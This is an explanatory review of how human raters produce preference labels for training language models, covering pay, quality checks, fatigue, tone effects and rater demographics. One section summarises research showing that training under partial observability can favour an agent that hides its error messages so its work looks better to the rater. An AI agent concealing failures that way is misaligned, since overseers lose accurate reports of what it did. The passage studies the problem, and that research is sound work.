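Google has also changed what raters do with subjects they don't know. Until December 2024, it told them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in, for example, coding or mathematics. Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google then told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could previously skip a specialised cardiology question. Under the new rule, the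 same rater can judge the answer's grammar and layout but not the medicine. The note could help Google discount the rating if someone uses it. Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers* reproduces Google's reply that these raters do many kinds of work for a range of its products.

Pay is much lower in some other countries. Raymond (2026) surveyed data workers in Egypt, who earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms, compared with a national minimum wage of $147. Three in four depended on that income to pay their bills. An AFP report, Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), quotes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. By contrast, Outlier advertises $30 to $50 an hour for specialists. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the local minimum wage. In an earlier study, which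 TIME covered in 2023, 250 platform workers spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests.

These accounts cover several different jobs. The worst strain appears in safety labelling and content moderation, where people look at violent or abusive material for hours. AFP's main witness outlined wounds in crime-scene photographs. One worker in the US survey had five minutes to check videos for rule-breaking, though a video could last three hours. Someone ranking two cover letters may have the same time limit and pay but doesn't see such material, so evidence of distress in moderation doesn't apply to preference ranking. The development agency GIZ (2026) recommends health standards specifically for high-risk data work.

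### What pay and checks reward

A piece rate rewards speed. If a platform pays $1.25 per comparison, a rater who spends five minutes on each earns $15 an hour, and one who spends ten minutes earns $7.50. Raters who take longer to check answers carefully earn less per hour, even though the developer benefits from their checking.

Hourly pay has the same effect if the employer pays only for the estimated time. The worker who checked videos said a ten-minute task might earn only five minutes' pay. Workers can lose even more when tasks expire. On some Outlier projects, a worker who went over an hour lost the whole hour's pay, so a rater at minute 55 had a strong incentive to submit whatever they had.

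*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) points out that paying workers for all the time they report gives them a reason to inflate their hours, and that most employers prefer flat rates because they are easy to budget. But to set a flat rate, an employer has to guess how long the task takes. The paper cites one study that overpaid by 168% and another that paid 16% less than the minimum wage it had aimed for.

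Employers also hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, which catches people who click at random. But someone has to know the answers beforehand, so the tests tend to use clear-cut questions. A rater who judges by tone will still pass whenever the better answer also sounds better. One worker in the US survey got weekly scores on such tests even though the training had covered only simple cases.

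When a reviewer's opinion decides the score, raters do best by guessing what the reviewer will say. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down. Managers suggested that the worker raise their average score by doing more tasks instead of pursuing an appeal.

### A model of checking and incentives

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how a company can recognise and reward careful work when raters may legitimately disagree. In their model, a rater treats a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels some of the same items, the chance that the two agree on one is

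P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (p_e − 1/2)

where p and p_e are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first answer. Suppose both are 60%. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who always flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. With a clearer pair, where both probabilities are 90%, the careful rater's agreement rises to 82%.

Real comparisons are often close. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need about 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per rater to be reasonably reliable. A company that could afford that many expert checks for every rater might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

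They propose giving raters some items twice, a check that survey designers also use. The chance of getting the same label both times is

P(same) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for inconsistency even when the rater is careful. In some of their simulations δ is 0.02, which means that an always-careful rater repeats 99% of choices and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 89%. About 60 repeated items would be enough to tell these two apart with at most a one-in-twenty chance of error either way.

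Real raters may be far less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people together repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If raters taking full care are this inconsistent, distinguishing the same two raters would take nearly 1,900 repeats. The participants could also rate two answers as about equal, so the 68% figure doesn't fit the formula exactly, but 0.02 still seems optimistic.

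In the second half of the model, the rater weighs pay against effort, and the company sees only the results of its checks. The company can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, or pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the company observes effort directly. With n checks, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore leaves about 44% of the shortfall under the bonus and 25% under proportional pay.

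The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates raters near the threshold. Raters far above it gain little from extra care, and those far below have little hope of reaching it. The shortfall from the ideal arises because raters dislike having their pay depend on luck. If they cared only about average pay, a suitable proportional scheme would match the ideal with any number of checks. These results come from proofs and simulations; nobody has tried the contracts on working raters.

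The most important assumption here is the coin flip, because it leaves out errors that raters have in common. A rater who always picks the more confident answer would score as perfectly careful on the consistency check and earn the maximum under proportional pay. The scheme could therefore reduce guessing but make it more profitable to rely on surface cues.

### What response time reveals

Labelling software can easily record how long each choice takes. Psychologists usually explain these times with the drift-diffusion model, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies to preference labels. In the model, a rater's leaning starts at zero and drifts, with random noise, towards the preferred answer at a speed equal to the reward difference d. The rater decides when the leaning reaches +1/2 or −1/2.

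This produces the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, together with a prediction about time:

average time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

In the response-time model, the average response time is 0.25 (in arbitrary units) when two answers are almost equal. It falls as the strength of preference, d, increases, to 0.23 at d = 1, where 73% of raters pick the favourite, and to 0.15 at d = 3, where 95% do. If each choice counts as +1/2 or −1/2, dividing the average choice by the average response time gives exactly d. The paper proves that a model given only choices can't learn to adapt to every new type of rater, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

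But speed can also come from carelessness. Suppose a rater decides on half as much evidence, at +1/4 or −1/4. At d = 1, this rater picks the favourite only 62% of the time and takes 0.06 units of time, less than half as long as a careful rater with a preference three times as strong. A developer who assumed normal care would estimate d as 2, double the true value. A tight time limit plausibly pushes raters to decide on less evidence, so the most rushed labels could appear to show the strongest preferences.

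The model also assumes that the evidence favours the same option throughout. But when a rater compares two texts, tone is obvious from the first lines, while a factual error may emerge only after several minutes. Longer texts also take longer to read, whatever the rater thinks of them.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing response times only within similar groups, such as the labels of a single rater, so that a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences. Within each group, the method sorts the choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the times, so a single long pause has a limited effect.

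Say a rater makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If s1 and s2 are the reward gaps that the model predicts for them, training maximises

e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + 1) × e^s2 / (e^s2 + 1)

The 1 in the formula stands for an imaginary choice with a gap of zero. Ranking it last pushes both real gaps above zero, meaning that the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. Gaps of 1.7 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one give a value of 0.42, and swapping the gaps gives 0.17. With only one choice in the group, the formula is the same as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

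On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the times made it considerably worse, which confirms that the improvement came from the timing information.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that recorded response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared model answers. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities and give reasons, so the times probably included much more than the time spent choosing.

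The same method did better when it replaced speed with agreement among the four raters who judged each pair. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points. Raters' own statements of how strongly they felt added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But if all four raters believe the same confidently stated mistake, the method counts their agreement as a strong preference and widens the reward gap in favour of the wrong answer.

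### Experiments that vary the time allowed

A direct test of how time limits affect labels would give raters different amounts of time to judge the same model answers, then compare the labels or the reward models trained on them. Such experiments appear to be rare, if any exist. One study set limits of 3 and 10 minutes, but it studied how training changes a model's answers, not the effect of the limits.

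The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of crowdwork. Lim and colleagues asked 30 people to identify the breed of dog in each of 250 photographs, choosing from a list of ten. Each photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, but participants had unlimited time to answer. Accuracy improved with longer viewing, but the gains shrank as the limit grew. Combining several people's answers kept the labels good despite the limits and identified photographs that needed a longer look. Participants' questionnaire scores also favoured the shorter limits.

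This is encouraging for simple labelling, but less so for preference ranking. The participants had studied examples and passed a test on the ten breeds, and a person can take in most of a photograph at once. Combining their answers worked, which suggests that mistakes on most photographs didn't all favour the same wrong breed. Comparing two long answers with a hidden factual error is harder, because hurried raters can all rely on the same misleading cue.

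Research on reading is arguably closer to preference labelling. Lim and colleagues cite work by Walczyk and colleagues in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure but worse under severe pressure. They also cite an experiment by Maddalena and colleagues in which crowdworkers judged whether a document was relevant to a search before it vanished from the screen. If preference labelling follows the pattern Walczyk and colleagues found, mild time limits could improve the labels. An experiment to test this would need to try several limits on answers with known faults that take different amounts of time to find.

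## Hard-to-check answers, fatigue and the shortcuts raters take

Extra time improves a label only if the rater spends it checking, which takes concentration. Psychologists call the mental effort a judgement demands its cognitive load. Long or technical answers raise the load because the rater has to follow an argument and look up unfamiliar facts. A list of criteria also raises it, since the rater must keep them all in mind and apply each separately. Raters also tire over a session, so the fiftieth comparison may get less thought than the first even if it is no harder.

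People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A rater who should decide whether an explanation of a tax rule is true may instead judge whether it sounds like an expert wrote it. This often works on human writing, because experts tend to sound like experts, but it works less well on language models, which can sound like experts even when they are wrong.

### Harder checks and blurred criteria

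Raters agree less when a fault is harder to find. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports how well crowdworkers agreed when looking for two kinds of factual error in summaries. Some errors add information that the source doesn't contain, while others distort what it does contain, for instance by swapping who did what. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the workers scored 0.56 for added information but only 0.19 for distortions. Distortions are presumably harder to catch because the summary and the source mention the same people and events.

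In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a similar gap in judgements of language models' answers. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Refusals also lowered the overall score much more than factual errors did.

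Some of the answers were decoys that responded to a different prompt. Raters scored the decoy below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked decoys as more likely to contain factual errors and self-contradictions, although an off-topic answer can be accurate and consistent. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their other ratings. If so, the ten separate judgements they are asked for may mostly reflect that one impression.

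### How assertive wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. They gave five language models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Raters then checked the answers for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the results for factual errors were:

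| Instruction to the model | Answers that raters marked as wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in those answers, compared with more than half as many in cautious ones. This happened even though the study combined several raters' marks by majority vote.

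The researchers' percentages are rough because they seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per style. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The raters' error figures are more reliable because they cover more answers. Those figures fell by about two thirds from the cautious style to the assertive one, but nothing in the researchers' sample suggests that real errors fell too.

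Assertive wording seems to make raters check less carefully for other flaws as well as factual errors. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, but raters marked it in only 1.2%, even though they could spot it without looking anything up. Complex vocabulary can also make an answer sound expert, but it had no significant effect on how many factual errors raters reported.

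Scores for assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), but this doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may come across as more assertive.

### Confidence, doubt and warmth

Later studies mostly confirm that tone can lead people to trust wrong answers too readily. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding on confidence to native speakers of other languages, such as Japanese and German. Friendliness can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed with a warm-toned chatbot more often than with a neutral one when the answer was wrong, but the difference was not significant when the answer was right.

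Preference labels suggest that raters punish doubt more than they reward confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the chosen and rejected answers of human preference datasets. Raters preferred hedged answers 8% less often than strongly worded ones and 9% less often than plain ones, so emphatic wording had no advantage over plain wording. The effect is small, and hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. Still, training on such labels could teach a model to drop "I think" even when the doubt is justified.

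Whether a hedge helps the reader depends on where it appears. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people used an AI partner's messages to judge its moves in a puzzle. One group saw hedges on the moves that were wrong. They thought the partner was less accurate overall, but they distinguished right moves from wrong ones better than people who saw generic messages, and about as well as people who could see the board. Another group saw about as many hedges, but these followed the model's measured uncertainty, which was a weak guide to its mistakes, and they didn't bring the same benefit.

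The type of hedge also matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in a model's answers but made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these ratings. Xu and colleagues found that players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained added hedges or emphatic phrases. Honest expressions of doubt can therefore leave users better informed but lower their approval of the model.

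### Length, layout and familiar phrasing

Length is harder to interpret because longer answers often do contain more of what people want. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers up to the point where repetition became a problem. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs designed to differ in quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Human judges picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so length cannot have been their only guide. The researchers later had 12 of the judges repeat some comparisons with the lengths reversed, but concluded that even this could not separate a bias towards length from a judgement of substance.

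The evidence on layout and familiar phrasing is thinner. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot answers. It warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting, and that a fast reply may seem more reliable than a slow one, but it does not measure these effects. People can also recognise some kinds of padding. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most human judges preferred an answer with specific technical details to the vague overview that automated preference models chose.

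### A close call or a hidden difference

An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that raters missed a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two cases by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

An answer's value here is how good the rater would judge it to be after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much the difference in value between two answers affects the rater's choice. When attention is zero, the difference has no effect. The default is the effect of everything else on the choice, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that the default is zero and that attention is the same for every pair.

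Suppose two pairs of answers have no default. In the first, the answers differ in value by only 0.1 and attention is 1. In the second, they differ by 2, but the difference is so hard to spot that attention is 0.05. The log-odds of picking the better answer are 0.1 for both pairs, so 52.5% of raters pick it and the reward model learns the same small lead. With full attention, 88% of raters would have picked the better answer in the second pair.

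The formula draws on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. It sets attention to 1 divided by the effort needed to check a fact, so a fact that is twice as hard to check gets half the attention. The formula doesn't strictly follow from the theory.

This is more worrying than Liu and colleagues' model, in which a coin-flipping rater is equally likely to be careless on any comparison, because attention in Xing's model can be lowest on the comparisons where a subtle fault matters most. More labels help, but halving attention roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which answer is better. If confident wording adds a default of −0.5 against the better answer in the hidden pair, raters choose that answer only 40% of the time, which produces a shared error.

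Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B and C have the same layout, which makes their differences easy to see, while A is organised differently and is hard to compare with either. With numbers that fit the example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A standard reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives B a reward of about 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B ranks first because raters prefer it to C by such a wide margin. In the earlier Borda count example, this result depended on a minority of raters with mistaken views, but uneven attention alone can produce it.

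Xing proves that any set of values can fit the observed choices if the defaults are free to vary, so labels alone aren't enough to determine whether raters missed a difference between two answers or the answers were close in quality. Pointing out the relevant facts to raters might distinguish the two cases, since this should make a missed difference obvious but have little effect on how raters compare answers that are close.

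Uneven attention may be detectable, because it can produce choices that a single score per answer cannot explain. If such scores explained every choice in the three-answer example, the log-odds for A over B (0.4) and B over C (2.0) would add up to 2.4 for A over C, and 92% of raters would prefer A to C instead of 60%. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between the answers of two AI models. Mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a result as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess appeared largest for coding questions, which are often hard to judge. But it is small, and it could also arise because the data combine different voters and different questions.

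### Fatigue and the order of items

Raters' judgements can drift over a session even when the items don't get harder. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports experiments by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets as hateful or offensive. As the task went on, they became slightly less likely to use either label. Fatigue or learning could explain this. People also judged a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one, which Beck calls initial evidence of a contrast effect.

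In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn had already found such effects in three datasets. A poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one, and people could become more or less likely to repeat the label they had just given.

If every rater sees the items in the same order, these effects become a shared error, because each item always benefits or suffers from the same neighbour. Beck recommends a random order, which gives each item different neighbours for different raters, so contrast effects largely average out. Random order can't remove a drift that affects everyone late in a session, but it spreads the drift evenly across items. It also conflicts with active learning, which saves money by using the model being trained to choose which item people label next.

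*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs that raters were labelling without much thought. Three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, and the researchers measured how many times in a row each person gave the same label. The average length of these runs grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. For two of the three people, long runs became more common in the same late batches where agreement fell most steeply. That pattern fits fatigue, but three people are too few to show how common it is.

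None of these experiments had people compare chatbot answers, but Xing's formula suggests what fatigue might do there. Suppose a correct but plain answer is better than its rival by 2, while the rival's polish creates a default of −0.5. With attention at 0.5, 62% of raters pick the correct answer. If fatigue cuts attention to 0.1, only 43% do. In this invented case, fatigue makes raters noisier and also leads most of them to prefer the wrong answer, because the polish is as easy to see as before while the content is harder to see.

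### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distress, as well as tiredness, could change what raters reward. They define a rater state shift as a sustained change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation, caused by working conditions and other pressures. The shift becomes a rater state confound when it alters the recorded label. If raters under the same conditions shift together, the result is correlated rater state bias.

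Distress could reach preference labels in two ways. A person might move from reviewing violent material to ranking chatbot answers and carry the strain over, or the ranking work might itself include prompts about abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and put off practical advice. They name this style "survival level emotional authenticity" and make five predictions:

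1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Trained models show the style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are in distress, affected models offer much more validation than redirection towards advice or resources.
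5. On borderline safety prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern trained models, and a company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately building a warm assistant. Records with timestamps and rater identities would allow a better test. The hypothesis would gain support if labels drifted after raters saw sensitive material, even after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, and would lose support if they stayed stable.

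The proposed audit looks for the style in a model's output. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. Software then measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and how often answers use clinical language.

A planned pilot would apply these measures to three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, to find out whether the measures work. It can't test the hypothesis about human raters, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the comparisons generated for that model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results yet.

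### Work that the rater cannot see

Even a rested, attentive rater can't judge what isn't on the screen. The simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, but raters couldn't tell because their camera view was limited. The same problem arises when an AI agent (a model that carries out a task with software tools) runs commands or reads web pages in the background and the rater sees only a summary or a log. Researchers call this partial observability.

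In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns when the rater sees only part of what happened. In their model, the rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt seems better on average under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can choose to hide error messages. With invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 1, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −1.5 because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows neither success nor an error, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore gives such a log an expected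 value of −0.3.

Training favours an agent that hides its errors, because its average value appears to be 0.35 when it is actually −0.25. An agent that shows its errors has an average value of 0, and the rater sees this accurately. Training stops favouring hiding only if the rater comes to believe that more than two thirds of silent logs conceal a failure.

But more suspicion isn't always better. For example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who takes this to mean that the agent skipped the step will push it to print a long, tedious log as proof. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value to avoid being underestimated. They call the opposite failure deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better than the best possible agent because the rater overestimates it more, and neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

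Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same view. If training then favours a behaviour that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the apparent value is higher and the true value is lower, overestimation must have increased or underestimation decreased. In the installation example, hiding errors adds 0.6 of overestimation, which turns −0.25 into 0.35.

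Lang and colleagues also tried training with a correct model of the rater's beliefs. This method found the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases, while standard training found it in none. In the fourth case, the comparisons didn't contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted. Real projects would also have to estimate the rater's beliefs, which may differ between raters.

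The experiments used simulated raters and very simple tasks, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Longer tasks probably make the problem worse, because raters can't read every step in a log of thousands of lines. Extra time helps if the evidence is buried in the log, but not if the agent never recorded it. In that case the rater needs to check the result directly, for example by running the installed program.

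## Who the raters are

Two raters who see the same answers, with equal time and energy, can still choose differently because they may want different things from an answer, know different facts, or be used to different kinds of English. A reward model learns the average of its raters' judgments, so the choice of raters partly determines the objective.

### A few people did much of the early work

OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (Ouyang et al.). It tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each test. It also scored replies that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive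 speech.

Of the nineteen contractors who later answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. The pool had changed a good deal in the two years since Stiennon and colleagues described OpenAI's 2020 summarisation raters as varied but "more likely to be White and American".

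Anthropic recruited differently, inviting US workers with a good record on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept the prolific workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges, and later added people from Upwork. They didn't screen anyone for agreement, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. According to the summary in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), 68% of the workers were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

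Such an uneven split makes a pool smaller than it looks. If w is each rater's share of the labels, then

effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of w² over all raters)

Anthropic's public dataset had 115 raters. If 20 of them supplied 4% of the labels each and the other 95 shared the rest equally, the effective number of raters is about 31. Any further unevenness would lower that number. A quirk of one of the 20 busiest raters then affects one label in 25, and collecting more labels from the same person doesn't dilute it.

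Screening also changes a rater pool's preferences. Testing for agreement with researchers selects people who share the researchers' judgement, including its mistakes. Selecting for good writing may favour people who value good writing. Neither method tests whether raters check facts, and Bai and colleagues didn't expect their workers to do much checking. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them. Other teams have screened more strictly, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that only 70 of about 200 candidates remained after an assessment.

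Newer public datasets spread the work more widely. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,500 raters from 75 countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present Meta's Community Alignment dataset, whose raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They also compare it with the two older datasets:

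| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 100% |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 99% |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 34% |

Meta's 3,603 raters were not the cross-section it wanted. It asked its supplier to match the age, gender, education and ethnicity of each country's AI users, but 69% of the Indian raters were men and 74% were under 35. In the United States, 77% had a degree or some graduate education. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone also needed some English, even to judge answers in Hindi or Italian, because the instructions and the explanations that auditors read were in English.

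Meta ran a second round of recruitment to correct the skew and selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but it couldn't balance education. Raters also had to complete ten practice tasks, some of which tested attention by including only one relevant answer. Meta removed more than 350 people for repeated low-quality work.

### When a difference is an error

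Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and two possible answers, one that offers comfort through faith and one that is secular. If secular raters prefer the secular answer 70% of the time and religious raters prefer it 20% of the time, it wins 60% of comparisons in a pool that is four-fifths secular, and its reward is 0.41 higher than the religious answer's. In an evenly split pool, it wins 45% of comparisons and its reward is 0.20 lower. Changing the mix of raters therefore reverses which answer gets the higher reward, even though no rater has made a mistake.

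Raters also differ in knowledge, which can lead to labelling errors. A rater who prefers the answer with the wrong date for the Suez Canal would presumably change the label after seeing an encyclopaedia. As a rough test, a label is an error if the rater would withdraw it on learning the facts. The religious rater wouldn't withdraw theirs, because they aren't missing any fact about the answers.

Raters' language habits can cause labelling errors, but they can also help raters notice real faults. An American rater may wrongly mark down a correct answer to a British user's question about football because it describes the game Americans call soccer. But if a Brazilian rater finds an answer meant for Brazilians stiff by the standards of Brazilian Portuguese, the fault is real. A reward model that receives only the labels can't distinguish these cases.

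Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the answer also depends on why the developer is asking. Raters may stand in for the developer, applying its judgement to cases it has no time to decide. In that role, a label that departs from the developer's view is wrong. Raters may instead supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative group entitled to help decide how a system behaves.

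These roles call for different people. A developer that wants stand-ins should hire raters who reproduce its choices, as OpenAI's agreement tests tended to select. A developer that wants evidence about medicine should hire people who know medicine. Evidence about community standards requires a cross-section of the community. Giving raters authority requires one too, and in Coyne's account the developer must also agree to be bound by the result. Low agreement between raters is a warning sign among stand-ins or medical experts, but in a representative pool it may accurately reflect disagreement in the community.

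Projects often mix the roles. A developer could recruit a diverse pool to represent the public, then dismiss anyone who often disagrees with its own labels. The remaining raters would come from many backgrounds but share the developer's opinions. Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing raters separately for each. Specialists might judge accuracy, while a representative group judges offensiveness.

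### Countries differ less than the people in them

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. Three answers differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

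Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Both explain much of the variation between countries in the original survey, which asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride.

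For everyday chatbot prompts, the five countries had similar distributions of values. Most people were near the middle, but every country had sizeable groups that leaned towards each combination of values. Replacing American raters with Indian ones might therefore change the average on these two dimensions very little, while still ignoring large minorities in both countries. The prompts were deliberately mundane, and countries could well differ more on politics or religion.

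How often people chose the default answer varied by country. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice would give 25%. Differences in taste could explain this variation, but so could translation, since only the Americans and about half of the Indians read the answers in English.

A varied pool of raters can express its differences only if the answers they choose between also differ. When Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same prompts, the English answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Sets of four answers generated in the usual way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised that to 60%.

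To test whether this matters for training, they had an AI judge choose between answers to PRISM's prompts as if it always preferred one kind of value, and trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, a small Llama model trained to prefer traditional values beat the version without this training on that measure 56% of the time, barely better than chance. With the more diverse answers, it did so 81% of the time. The judge's preference was the same in both cases, so the weaker result came from PRISM's answers, not from the people or programs choosing between them.

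### Changing the raters and the recipe together

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues traced differences between groups of raters into trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were objectionable.

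Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. Based on the statistical method, these percentages appear to be changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, the differences are smaller than they sound. When a woman has a 50% chance of giving a rating above some level, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance.

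Most of the disagreement was within groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 both among women and among men, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. Knowing a rater's gender or politics therefore does little to predict how that person will judge a particular answer, even though the group averages differ.

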